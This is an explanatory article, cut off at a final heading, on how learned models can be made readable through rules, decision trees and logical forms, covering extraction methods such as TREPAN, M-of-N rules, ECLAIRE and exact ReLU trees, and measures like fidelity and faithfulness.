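# How symbolic and granular knowledge structures make learned models readable

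## What does it mean to represent what a model has learned?

Symbolic and granular knowledge structures are explicit forms in which people can write down what a machine-learning model has learned, such as rules, decision trees, logical formulas and fuzzy categories. They are needed because most current models store their knowledge in a form that people can't readily interpret. A neural network stores it in weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs fit the examples. A large network has billions of weights, and even someone with access to all of them can't work out how the network will treat a given loan applicant or X-ray without running it.

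The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s ran on explicit rules, and MYCIN, a medical one, could display the rules behind a diagnosis. According to *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026), a review of symbolic methods for explaining neural networks, such systems were easy to trace but brittle, and they scaled badly to noisy settings. Neural networks handled raw data much better, but their outputs could no longer be traced to explicit rules.

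### A neuron that approves loans

A model with three weights is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose a bank approves loans using a single neuron. Its three inputs are whether the applicant has a steady income, has savings, and has no past default, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and approves the loan if the sum reaches a threshold. If every weight is 1 and the threshold is 2, it approves the loan whenever at least two inputs are yes.

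| Steady income | Savings | No past default | Loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | refuse |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | refuse |
| no | no | yes | refuse |
| no | no | no | refuse |

Now suppose training had ended with the weights 0.62, 0.55 and 0.71 and a threshold of 1. Any two of these weights add up to more than 1 and no single one does, so the table stays the same. The three inputs are interchangeable, because swapping the answers to any two questions never changes the decision. But someone who saw that "no past default" has the largest weight might well conclude, wrongly, that a clean record counts for most in this bank's decisions. Infinitely many other settings of the weights give the same eight decisions.

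The table gives the neuron's decision for every combination of inputs. It is short here, but each additional yes/no input doubles the number of rows, so twenty inputs need 1,048,576 rows.

In a larger network, the outputs of one layer of neurons become the inputs of the next. Stan and colleagues give several reasons why such a network cannot be understood by inspecting it. Its behaviour depends on many weights at once. Each layer adds a nonlinear step, such as the threshold above, so small changes combine in ways that are hard to predict. The network may also rely on shortcuts, meaning correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people concerned.

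Some individual neurons stand for something recognisable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to Geoffrey Hinton, who showed in 1986 that networks learn representations distributed over several units, with some neurons encoding identifiable properties. Later researchers found neurons that track quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts with no apparent connection. Under Barez and colleagues' causal definition, a polysemantic neuron must be strongly active for each concept, and changing its activation must affect the behaviour that goes with each.

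Some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Dreyer and colleagues on the image classifier ResNet50, where one neuron was highly active for lipstick and wild boars, and another for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Language models have such neurons too. *NeuronScope* (2026) broke down the explanations for one neuron in the fifth layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, and found that the pieces fell into several well-separated clusters of meaning. This single example doesn't show how common such neurons are.

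Part of the reason is plain algebra. Write the activations of a layer as a vector *h* and the weights of the next layer as a matrix *W*, so that the next layer receives *Wh*. For any invertible matrix *R*,

*Wh* = (*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*).

One can therefore mix the activations with *R* and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights without changing anything downstream. The multiplication doesn't tie a concept to one neuron rather than to a blend of many. The nonlinear step acts on each neuron separately, which removes some of this freedom and pushes networks towards neurons with one meaning. However, *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* notes that mixed neurons remain.

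### A stand-in that people can read

In artificial intelligence, a knowledge representation is a set of explicit structures that stand for what is known and that someone can reason with. The classic account, *What is a Knowledge Representation?* (Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits, 1993), describes five roles. A representation is a stand-in for the thing it describes. It commits its user to certain terms for thinking about the world, carries a partial theory of reasoning, organises knowledge so that a computer can work with it efficiently, and serves as a medium of human expression. For trained models, the roles of stand-in and medium of expression matter most, and they are in tension.

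Someone planning how to assemble a bicycle reasons with stand-ins for the wheels and chain before touching any parts. Davis and colleagues ask what each stand-in represents and how closely it matches the real thing. A stand-in for a natural object is never completely accurate, because only the object itself is. Whatever the stand-in leaves out can lead to a wrong conclusion, even when the reasoning is careful. Davis and colleagues make an exception for formal objects, such as mathematical ones, which a machine can represent exactly.

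A trained network is a formal object, so a copy of its weights is a perfect stand-in for it, but the copy is as unreadable as the original. When a readable form of a network loses something, the loss therefore comes from a representation's other role, as a medium people can use. For this role, Davis and colleagues care less about what a notation can express in principle than about how easily it does so, because people have to be able to use it "without heroic effort". A footnote in their 1993 paper considers machines that form their own representations from experience. Davis and colleagues remark that such machines will be unable to explain their conclusions if people cannot understand those representations. Most of the models now in use fit this description, which was hypothetical when the paper was written.

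The choice of form also determines what a reader sees. MYCIN represented medicine as a set of associations between symptoms and diseases. INTERNIST, another diagnostic program of the period, represented it as a collection of typical diseases to match the patient against. Both are readable, but a doctor would learn different things about the same task from each.

The units of such forms are symbols and granules. A symbol is a discrete named unit, such as "has savings", that can be combined with others under fixed rules. The bank records balances to the cent, and somebody decided that balances above a certain amount count as savings and treated them all alike. An information granule is a group of values or cases that we treat as a unit because they are similar, close together or indistinguishable, and the symbol is its name. Granularity is how coarse or fine the granules of a description are.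 In *Granular Computing*, Pedrycz separates numeric, symbolic and granular ways of characterising a concept and regards them as complementary, each with its own limits. Deciding where a granule ends is a problem in itself. The loan table does not show this problem, although an applicant one euro short of "savings" falls in a different row from one who just qualifies.

Logic distinguishes a concept's intension, the condition that defines it, from its extension, the set of cases that satisfy the condition. For "applicant whom the neuron approves", the intension is "at least two of the three inputs are yes" and the extension is the four "approve" rows of the table. "At most one input is no" is a different wording with the same extension. A trained network determines an extension, since we can run it on any case and see the result, but it comes with no written intension. Representing what the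 model has learned means writing an intension that fits, and there may be several.

### Imitating the model, translating it, or building it to be read

A readable form can relate to a model in three ways, and they do not support the same claims.

The first is imitation, in which someone fits a separate readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the original. Davis and colleagues use "surrogate" for any representation, but work on explaining models uses it in this narrower sense. For the loan neuron, an auditor would submit the eight kinds of applicant, record the decisions, and fit a readable model to the records. The auditor doesn't need to look inside the original, so the method also works on a model that a company keeps behind an interface. However, because the method uses only the original's outputs, the surrogate is evidence only about those outputs.

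Translation requires looking inside the network and naming its parts. This is trivial for the loan neuron, since each weight belongs to one named input, but takes work for a polysemantic neuron. *DUNE* (2026) sorts what drives such a neuron into clusters, one per concept, and replaces the neuron with one subunit for each cluster. Each incoming weight goes to the subunit or subunits whose concepts clearly dominate it. If no concept does, all the subunits share the weight equally. The pieces always add up to the original weight, which is meant to keep the network's behaviour unchanged.

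Other researchers look for features instead of single neurons. Features are directions or units in a network's activations that respond to a recognisable property of the input. Barez and colleagues warn that a network may use concepts for which people have no word. They also warn that finding one direction that controls whether a language model refuses a request, for example, does not show that the network represents refusal in no other way.

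The remaining option is to choose a readable structure before training and make the model compute with it. The bank would fix the form of its decision procedure, and training would only fill it in. In principle, nothing would then have to be imitated or decoded. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) objects that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone verifies it. Its example is attention, which lets a network give more weight to some words of its input than to others. Researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the model reaches its output.

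### Accuracy, fidelity, faithfulness and size

Researchers often confuse the four quantities used to judge a readable form. The loan example shows how they differ.

Accuracy measures how well a model matches the world. If the bank knows how 100 past loans turned out, and the neuron would have decided 80 of them correctly, its accuracy is 80%.

Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the readable form and the model give the same output. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) computes it with the same formulas as accuracy, but with the model's output in place of the true answer. A surrogate with 100% fidelity to the neuron therefore gets the same 80 loans right and repeats all 20 mistakes. An auditor should want this, because a surrogate that corrected the mistakes would hide them.

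A surrogate's fidelity depends on which inputs one counts and how much weight each gets. A surrogate that matches the model on seven of eight rows has a fidelity of 87.5% if the rows weigh equally, but 60% if four applicants in ten fall into the row it gets wrong. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, also lists versions that measure fidelity only in the neighbourhood of one case, or separately for each class where one outcome is rare.

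A surrogate with high fidelity to a model can still be much less accurate than the model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted surrogates to networks that predict numerical quantities. Some high-fidelity surrogates lost the network's gains over simpler models, and in several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. If a network is only slightly more accurate than a linear model, the small part of its behaviour that the surrogate misses can be the part that made it more accurate.

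Faithfulness is the degree to which the readable form describes how the model reaches its output. A printed copy of the loan table has perfect fidelity but doesn't describe the neuron's process, because the neuron multiplies, adds and compares rather than looking up a row. Similarly, the statement "a clean record adds most to the sum" is true of the neuron with the weights 0.62, 0.55 and 0.71 but false of the one with three equal weights, and comparing outputs cannot tell the two neurons apart. The same gap appears in large models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studied open language models as proxies for closed ones and found that agreement in predictions does not imply agreement about which parts of the input produced them.

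Jacovi and Goldberg also separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds right but has little to do with how the model reached that prediction. That may be the worst case, because nothing prompts the judge to doubt the explanation. They want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must deviate from it somewhere. They add that terminology in this literature varies, with some authors writing "fidelity" instead of "faithfulness".

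Size is the easiest property to measure. According to *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), researchers estimate how hard a form is to read by counting its rules, its non-zero weights or the features a tree uses in its splits. The count should be low because a reader has to carry out the surrogate's computation in their head. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues that an explanation which needs a complex surrogate only shifts the problem to the surrogate. But a short form can still be hard to read. Stan and colleagues stress that comprehension also depends on the form's logical structure and on whether its terms mean anything in the reader's field.

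### What researchers have built so far

Stan and colleagues sorted 273 studies by the point at which symbols enter. In 79 of them (29%) the researchers extract: they leave a trained network as it is and derive a symbolic form whose predictions approximate it. Another 71 (26%) inject symbolic knowledge during training, typically by minimising

*L*(θ) + λ *L*<sub>sym</sub>(θ; *C*),

where θ stands for the weights, *L* is the error on the task, *L*<sub>sym</sub> measures how badly the network violates a set of conditions *C*, and λ sets the price of a violation. The largest group, 123 studies (45%), consists of hybrids, in which a symbolic step is part of the computation that produces the output.

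These groups only partly match the three relations above. Extraction mostly yields surrogates, and hybrids have their structure built in. Injection is harder to place, because a penalty can push a network to follow a rule without guaranteeing that it does or making the rest of the network more readable. No group covers translating a network's parts.

The balance has shifted away from extraction, which accounts for 37 studies from 2020 to 2022 and 35 from 2023 to June 2025. Over the same periods, hybrids rose from 46 to 69 and injection from 18 to 42. These counts cover publications in English, nearly all from highly ranked journals and conferences, and measure where researchers put their effort rather than what worked. The search also depended on vocabulary, so according to the review it can miss work central to the subject when its authors never use words like "symbolic" or "logic". Eleven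 of the 273 studies were included only because experts named them during peer review.

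## How are rules and decision trees extracted from a trained network?

Rule sets and decision trees were still the most common form of explanation in the studies that Stan and colleagues reviewed. A rule states conditions and a conclusion, such as "if the applicant has savings and no past default, approve". A decision tree is a series of tests in which each answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output.

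There are two main ways to extract rules or decision trees from a trained network. Pedagogical methods treat the network as a black box and fit a tree or a set of rules to it as a surrogate. In decompositional methods, a program writes rules for the network's individual units or layers, then combines them into one description.

### One decision in three forms

The shortest way to write the loan neuron's decision is an M-of-N rule, which applies when at least M of N listed conditions hold:

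- Approve if at least 2 of these 3 hold: steady income, savings, no past default.

Without counting, the same decision takes three conjunctions, which are rules whose conditions must all hold:

- If steady income and savings, approve.
- If steady income and no past default, approve.
- If savings and no past default, approve.

A tree that tests one input at a time needs five tests and has six leaves:

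- Steady income?
  - Yes. Savings?
    - Yes: approve.
    - No. Free of past defaults?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
  - No. Savings?
    - Yes. Free of past defaults?
      - Yes: approve.
      - No: refuse.
    - No: refuse.

All three forms match the neuron on all eight kinds of applicant, so each has a fidelity of 100%. But they can give a reader different impressions. The tree starts with income, which makes income look most important, although any of the three inputs could come first. One of its paths approves applicants with a steady income, no savings and no past default. Having no savings doesn't help the applicant, and it appears in the path only because the tree had already tested savings.

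The difference in size grows quickly. Suppose a bank asks eleven yes/no questions and approves anyone with at least six yes answers. That is still one M-of-N rule. Written as conjunctions, it becomes 11!/(6! × 5!) = 462 rules with six conditions each, one for every way of choosing six questions from eleven. A tree that tests one input at a time can stop only at the sixth yes or the sixth no, so it has 924 leaves. All three forms make the same decisions, so the number of rules or leaves depends on the notation as well as the model.

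Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, discuss a similar case from a standard test of learning programs, the concept "exactly two of these six conditions hold". It can be written as 15 conjunctions of six conditions each, or as a single rule with two M-of-N parts. The first part requires that at least two conditions hold, and the second excludes cases where at least three do. Only four of the 25 learning programs in that test learned the concept perfectly.

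### Querying the network from outside

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik introduced a black-box method called TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Ordinary tree-learning programs, such as C4.5, work from a fixed set of examples. Each test divides the examples among its branches, so tests near the bottom of the tree are chosen using very few examples. TREPAN avoids this shortage because it can generate new examples and label them with the network.

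The program begins by running the training examples through the network and replacing their true labels with the network's outputs. It then grows the tree one leaf at a time, starting where a further test could improve fidelity most. To find that place it computes, for each leaf *n*,

*f*(*n*) = reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

where reach is the estimated share of all cases that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that 40% of cases reach, with 90% fidelity, scores 0.04. A leaf that 5% of cases reach, with 50% fidelity, scores 0.025, so TREPAN expands the busier leaf first even though it is the more accurate of the two.

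Before choosing a test for a leaf, TREPAN adds generated cases to the examples there until it has at least 1,000. It draws a random value for each input from a distribution estimated on the training data, and every generated case must satisfy the tests higher up on the same path. Because TREPAN models each input separately, some cases may combine values that never occur together in practice, so the tree can describe the network's behaviour on unrealistic applicants or patients.

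Each test is an M-of-N condition that TREPAN builds step by step. It scores each candidate by its gain ratio, which is how much the test reduces uncertainty about the network's output, divided by the uncertainty about which branch a case will take. For the loan neuron, with all eight kinds of applicant equally common, the single test "steady income" scores 0.19. TREPAN can then add a condition and either keep the required number the same or raise it by one. Adding savings and raising the number gives "both steady income and savings", which scores 0.38. Adding the third input without raising the number again gives "at least 2 of 3", which scores 1 and completes the tree with one test and two leaves.

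The program stops splitting a leaf once there is 95% confidence that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the cases that reach it. In their experiments, Craven and Shavlik also limited every tree to 15 tests, because some networks would otherwise need very large trees.

The experiments used four tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 examples), recognising promoters in DNA (468), finding DNA that codes for proteins (20,000), and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes (435). Promoters are the stretches of DNA where a cell starts to read a gene. The networks were small, with at most 40 hidden units in a single layer. The table compares TREPAN's trees with trees that C4.5 learned directly from the data.

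| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests in C4.5 tree | Tests in TREPAN tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

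On every task, the trees TREPAN extracted from networks were more accurate than the trees C4.5 learned directly from the data, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. TREPAN's trees also had fewer tests, but each M-of-N test lists several conditions. Counted by conditions, TREPAN's promoter trees were about twice as large as C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2), while its protein-coding trees were much smaller (36 against 155). Craven and Shavlik used these counts to measure comprehensibility and did not test the trees on readers.

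The promoter trees also reproduced only around 40% of the networks' mistakes, a weakness that the accuracy column doesn't show. The networks were wrong on 9.4% of cases and the trees on 12.4%, and their outputs differed on 14.3%. Since there are only two possible answers, both were wrong on about 3.75% of cases. For the congressional votes, the same calculation gives more than 80% of the networks' mistakes. An auditor using the trees to look for the networks' errors would therefore have found most of them in the voting task but missed most of them in the promoter task.

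### Reading the network unit by unit

Towell and Shavlik had already studied promoters with a method that uses the network's internal structure. They started with rules from the biological literature, which a program called KBANN turned into a network. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and strong weights connect it to its conditions. KBANN also adds weak links to other inputs, so that training can discover conditions the biologists left out. The promoter network had 228 inputs, four for each of 57 positions in the DNA. On their own, the original rules rejected all 106 examples, half of which were promoters.

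To extract rules from a trained network, Towell and Shavlik assume that every unit is either almost fully on or almost fully off, so that it behaves like a yes/no rule. They also assume that a unit which stood for a particular region of DNA before training still stands for it afterwards. They inspected their networks and found that this was usually true. The units of an ordinary network are not given meanings before training, and no single name would fit a polysemantic neuron.

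The obvious way to extract rules from a unit is to search for every set of incoming links whose weights add up to more than the threshold. Towell and Shavlik call this approach SUBSET. For the loan neuron, it returns the three conjunctions above. The number of possible sets doubles with every additional link, so programs have to limit the search. Saito and Nakano used a similar method in 1988. They allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

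Towell and Shavlik noticed that these long lists often contained M-of-N rules in disguise, and designed a method to find them directly. It has six steps:

1. Group the links into each unit by similar weight, merging groups until none are closer than 0.25.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight.
3. Remove groups that can't change whether the unit is on, or that never matter for a training example.
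4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, because the earlier steps may have shifted when units switch on.
5. Write one rule per unit from the remaining weights and threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights with plain counting.

In the version of the loan neuron with weights 0.62, 0.55 and 0.71 and a threshold of 1, all three links fall into one group with an average weight of about 0.63. Two links together add up to about 1.25, which is over the threshold, and one alone is not, so the result is the "2 of 3" rule. Averaging erases the differences between the weights, which reduces faithfulness somewhat but does not reduce fidelity.

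The removal step matters more in larger units. One of Towell and Shavlik's examples has seven links, four with a weight of 1.1 and three with a weight of 6.1. The four weak links together contribute at most 4.4. If the threshold lies between 10.5 and 12.2, the unit exceeds it exactly when at least two strong links are active, regardless of the weak ones. The method therefore drops the weak links and writes the rule as "2 of 3".

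Towell and Shavlik tested the method on promoters and on splice junctions, which are the boundaries of the DNA that a cell cuts out when making a protein. The extracted rules' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from the networks' on both tasks. Fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions, compared with around 87% for SUBSET on both. However, they measured fidelity on the training examples, so their figures are not comparable with TREPAN's, which come from cases held back from training.

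SUBSET produced 322 rules for promoters and 364 for splice junctions, while the M-of-N method summarised a promoter network with 3,000 links in nine rules. Not all nine are easy to read, and Towell and Shavlik themselves call the rules "somewhat murky". Several still contain weights, because the method replaces a weighted rule with plain counting rules only if five or fewer are enough. One applies when 3.8 times the number of matches to one DNA pattern, plus 3.0 times the matches to a second, minus 3.0 times the matches to a third, exceeds 10.

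The original rule set included a biological requirement, a certain twist in the DNA. The extracted rules showed, as the weights did not, that the trained network no longer required it. SUBSET's rules also dropped the requirement, as did a program that revises rules without any network, so the change is unlikely to be an artefact of the extraction.

Towell and Shavlik also reported fidelity separately for cases the network got wrong. In those cases, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network only 31% of the time for splice junctions and 10% for promoters. So the weakness in TREPAN's promoter trees also affects a method that extracts rules from the weights, and overall fidelity can be 99% despite this weakness if the network makes few mistakes.

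### Deeper networks

The M-of-N method depends on a network built from named rules. DeepRED removes this requirement and works on networks with many layers. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) explains how DeepRED works and why it is slow.

DeepRED works backwards from the output. It fits decision trees that predict the output from the activations of the last hidden layer, which gives rules such as "if unit 3 is above 0.4 and unit 7 is below 0.1, approve". Conditions on hidden units mean little to a reader, so DeepRED replaces each one with rules about the previous layer, and repeats this until only inputs remain. The number of rules multiplies at each layer, so the running time grows exponentially with the depth of the network. For example, if a rule has three conditions and each is replaced by four rules, combining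 them gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, ECLAIRE, avoids the multiplication. For each hidden layer, it fits rules that go straight from that layer's activations to the network's final output. For each of these rules, it labels every training case by whether the whole "if" part is true or false, then fits a new tree that predicts this label from the inputs. A rule with three conditions therefore needs one new tree rather than three sets of rules to combine. ECLAIRE adds together the results from different rules, and the final rules decide by majority vote.

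The running time of the standard version grows no faster than *dN*³*m*, where *d* is the number of hidden layers, *N* is the number of training cases and *m* is the maximum number of units in a layer. Doubling the number of layers doubles this bound, and doubling the number of cases multiplies it by eight. The standard version is still slow on large datasets, but its running time grows far more slowly than an exponential.

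Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with DeepRED and a faster variant of DeepRED on six tasks, including breast cancer prognosis and particle detection. They found that ECLAIRE's rule sets were more accurate and smaller, and took orders of magnitude less computation. *xDNN(ASP)* (2026) cites an accuracy of 91.8% (± 2.6 points) for the rules ECLAIRE extracted from a network with three hidden layers.

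ECLAIRE uses a network's hidden layers to find rules, but the finished rules relate inputs directly to outputs, just like a surrogate fitted from outside. Using the hidden layers can produce rules that imitate the network better, but those rules still don't describe how it computes. Someone still has to measure their fidelity, and proving that they match the network on every possible input is a separate task that takes a lot of computation.

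### Rule extraction in 2026

Researchers still use both routes. *xDNN(ASP)* extracts rules written in answer set programming, a logic-based programming language. Across five network designs with accuracies of 95.1% to 96.3%, the extracted rules were 92.6% to 94% accurate, while a decision tree learned directly from the same data was 84.4% accurate. As with TREPAN, the rules were slightly less accurate than the network but more accurate than a tree learned without it. The paper presents this accuracy as a sign of high fidelity, although the rules and the network may still make mistakes on different cases.

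*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) presents a method for extracting rules from a simplified kind of graph network, which classifies items by their own properties and those of their neighbours. On the Cora dataset, the method reached 90.7% fidelity with 77 rules, compared with 78.6% and 318 rules for an earlier method. On PubMed, it reached 99.9% with 31 rules, compared with 69.7% and 153 rules. Using more rules therefore does not necessarily match the network more closely, and much depends on which conditions the rules can use.

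Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) give the most detailed results in *NeuroRule*. Their black-box program finds rules by simulated evolution. It starts with 100 rule sets, keeps those whose outputs best match the network's, combines and alters them, and repeats this for 200 generations. A second version also favours rule sets with fewer conditions.

They trained small networks, with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, on three medical datasets. To see what happens with unusual patients, they trained each network only on cases with values near the middle of the range and kept the extreme cases for testing. The table shows the results for the version that favours short rule sets, with the middle 90% of the data counted as typical.

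| Dataset | Typical cases: network | Typical cases: rules | Extreme cases: network | Extreme cases: rules | Conditions | Conditions without pressure to be short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 97.9% | 96.1% | 88.7% | 93.7% | 1.9 | 73.3 |
| Heart disease | 88.0% | 86.8% | 74.4% | 83.1% | 6.5 | 75.0 |
| Diabetes | 72.6% | 71.6% | 69.7% | 70.7% | 13.9 | 101.2 |

The drop in size is the clearest result. With two other ways of dividing the data, the short rule sets also averaged between 1.5 and about 10 conditions, while those evolved for agreement alone had between 39 and 197. Accuracy hardly fell and often improved. The count slightly understates the complexity of the rules, because a condition that compares two features or raises a feature to a power still counts as one condition.

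It is less clear that the network contributed much. Kodavanti and colleagues compared NeuroRule with EVOTER, which evolves the same kind of rules directly from the data. When both programs favoured short rule sets, their accuracies on typical cases never differed by more than 0.8 percentage points, and each was ahead about half the time. NeuroRule's rule sets were smaller than EVOTER's in six of the nine comparisons, although the paper describes them as consistently smaller. TREPAN's advantage over C4.5 was larger, between 1 and 11 points.

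In one comparison on extreme breast cancer cases, the extracted rules were right 92.5% of the time and the network only 75.9%. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that short rules capture general principles and ignore noise. Towell and Shavlik gave a similar explanation in 1993, when some of their extracted rules beat the original networks. On the promoter task, that advantage disappeared once they trained the networks to overfit less. The 16.6-point gap in the breast cancer comparison means that the rules and the network disagreed on at least 16.6% of the extreme cases. The rules may be the better model to use, but they are a poor guide to what the network does with unusual patients. Kodavanti and colleagues' paper gives no separate fidelity figures, although the program optimises agreement with the network.

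Kodavanti and colleagues also tried NeuroRule without the original data. They generated random patients, with each value between the lowest and highest in the dataset, and used the network to label them. The resulting rules were between 0.7 and 7.5 points less accurate on typical patients than rules evolved on real cases for agreement alone. They attribute this to the network making unreliable decisions where it had little training data, which the rules also copied. If so, the rules may have faithfully copied network behaviour that rarely matters for real patients. TREPAN generates cases according to how common each value is, which would probably reduce this problem, but the paper doesn't test it.

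El-Din, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bern2Edge*, use rules for a different purpose, to run a model on small, cheap chips. They train a compact second network to imitate the original. Each of its units applies a learned curve, which the program divides at its peaks and troughs into stretches that only rise or only fall. The program uses these stretches as conditions for candidate rules, then picks a small set of rules that covers many cases with few errors. Using the rules lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. Since the rules come from the second network, they describe the original only as well as that network imitates it. Their conditions also refer to weighted sums inside the network, so a person would find them harder to read than a condition like "has savings".

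### Exact trees

All the methods so far lose some accuracy in reproducing a network of realistic size. For many networks this loss is avoidable in principle, because some decision tree gives exactly the same output as the network for every input.

This works for networks made of ReLU units, which are very common. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, and otherwise outputs zero. So each unit is either off, with output zero, or on, in which case it passes the sum along unchanged. For a network with one hidden layer, leaving out constant terms, this means

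*W*₂ max(0, *W*₁*x*) = *W*₂*AW*₁*x*,

where *x* is the input, *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of the two layers, and *A* is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Once we know which units are on, *W*₂*AW*₁ is a fixed matrix, and the network is an ordinary linear formula. The same argument applies layer by layer in deeper networks.

Two ReLU units are enough to make the loan decision. If *s* is the number of yes answers, the formula

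*y* = max(0, *s* − 1) − max(0, *s* − 2)

gives 0 when *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 when *s* is 2 or 3. To turn it into a tree, we test each unit in turn. If *s* is not above 1, both units are off and *y* = 0. If *s* is above 1 but not above 2, only one is on and *y* = *s* − 1. If *s* is above 2, both are on and *y* = (*s* − 1) − (*s* − 2) = 1. The remaining combination is impossible, since *s* can't be above 2 without being above 1, so the tree has two tests and three leaves.

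*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) gives an algorithm for this conversion, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that an equivalent tree exists for every ReLU network whose signals run only forwards. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to convolutional networks, which are used for images, and recurrent networks, which process sequences. If a network's units have smooth curves, the conversion must approximate them with straight pieces, so the resulting tree is not exact.

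Such a tree has a fidelity of 100%. It also follows the network's internal computation much more closely than the other forms do, because each test corresponds to one unit of the network and each path records which units were on. But the tree can become very large, because it needs a level for every hidden unit and each level can double the number of branches. Five hidden units give up to 32 combinations. The networks in the NeuroRule experiments have 48 hidden units, which give up to 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion. Many combinations are impossible, as in the loan example, and a program can remove those branches. But finding and storing the remaining branches is difficult, and Monke and colleagues expect problems with larger tasks such as image recognition.

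Even a small exact tree may be hard to read, because each test compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. A test in the loan tree above checks whether *s* is above 1, which is easy to read only because all the weights are equal. In a trained network with 57 inputs, a single test can contain 57 different weights, which makes it as hard to interpret as a neuron. Monke and colleagues therefore explain an output by using the linear formulas at the tree's leaves to calculate how much each input contributed, rather than by presenting the tree itself. The list of contributions is short enough to read but no longer shows how the network combines its inputs.

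## Can a network be built so that its knowledge is readable from the start?

A short set of rules extracted from a network usually gives a different output from the network on some inputs, and a decision tree that matches the network exactly is usually too large to read. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that for high-stakes decisions, such as those in bail or medicine, people should train a model they can read from the start.

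Rudin's main objection to surrogates is that a readable one cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, nobody would need the original. A surrogate with 90% fidelity gives the wrong account of one case in ten, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

Even a surrogate with high fidelity can mislead. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate that used race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other inputs correlated with race. If so, the surrogate would predict the scores well but misrepresent how COMPAS computes them.

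She proposes replacing such scores with models like this one, which a program called CORELS learned from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
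- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If clerks mistype 1% of inputs and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain at least one error.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

With λ = 0.01, a rule stays in the list only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. The program can prove that no other list scores better, and it took less than a minute on the Broward County data.

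### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for data whose columns already mean something, such as age or debt. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team more than switching algorithms, because it exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a black box with an explanation attached, but readable models predicted just as well.

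Rudin also argues from theory that a finite dataset often allows many different models that are almost equally accurate. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. This is a reason to expect accurate, readable models, but it doesn't guarantee one for a given task or provide a way to find it. Rudin concedes that the search is computationally hard and requires expertise in the field, and that companies earn more from models they can keep secret.

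Stan and colleagues are more cautious. They write that the move from rules to neural networks often improved accuracy but reduced interpretability, though they note that some researchers dispute this. Craven and Shavlik's experiments partly support both sides. C4.5's trees were less accurate than the networks on every task, but TREPAN's trees, which were also readable, came closer each time. So much of C4.5's shortfall came from how it searched and which tests it could use. Rudin also criticizes C4.5's search, which adds one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do.

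### Neurons that compute "and" and "or"

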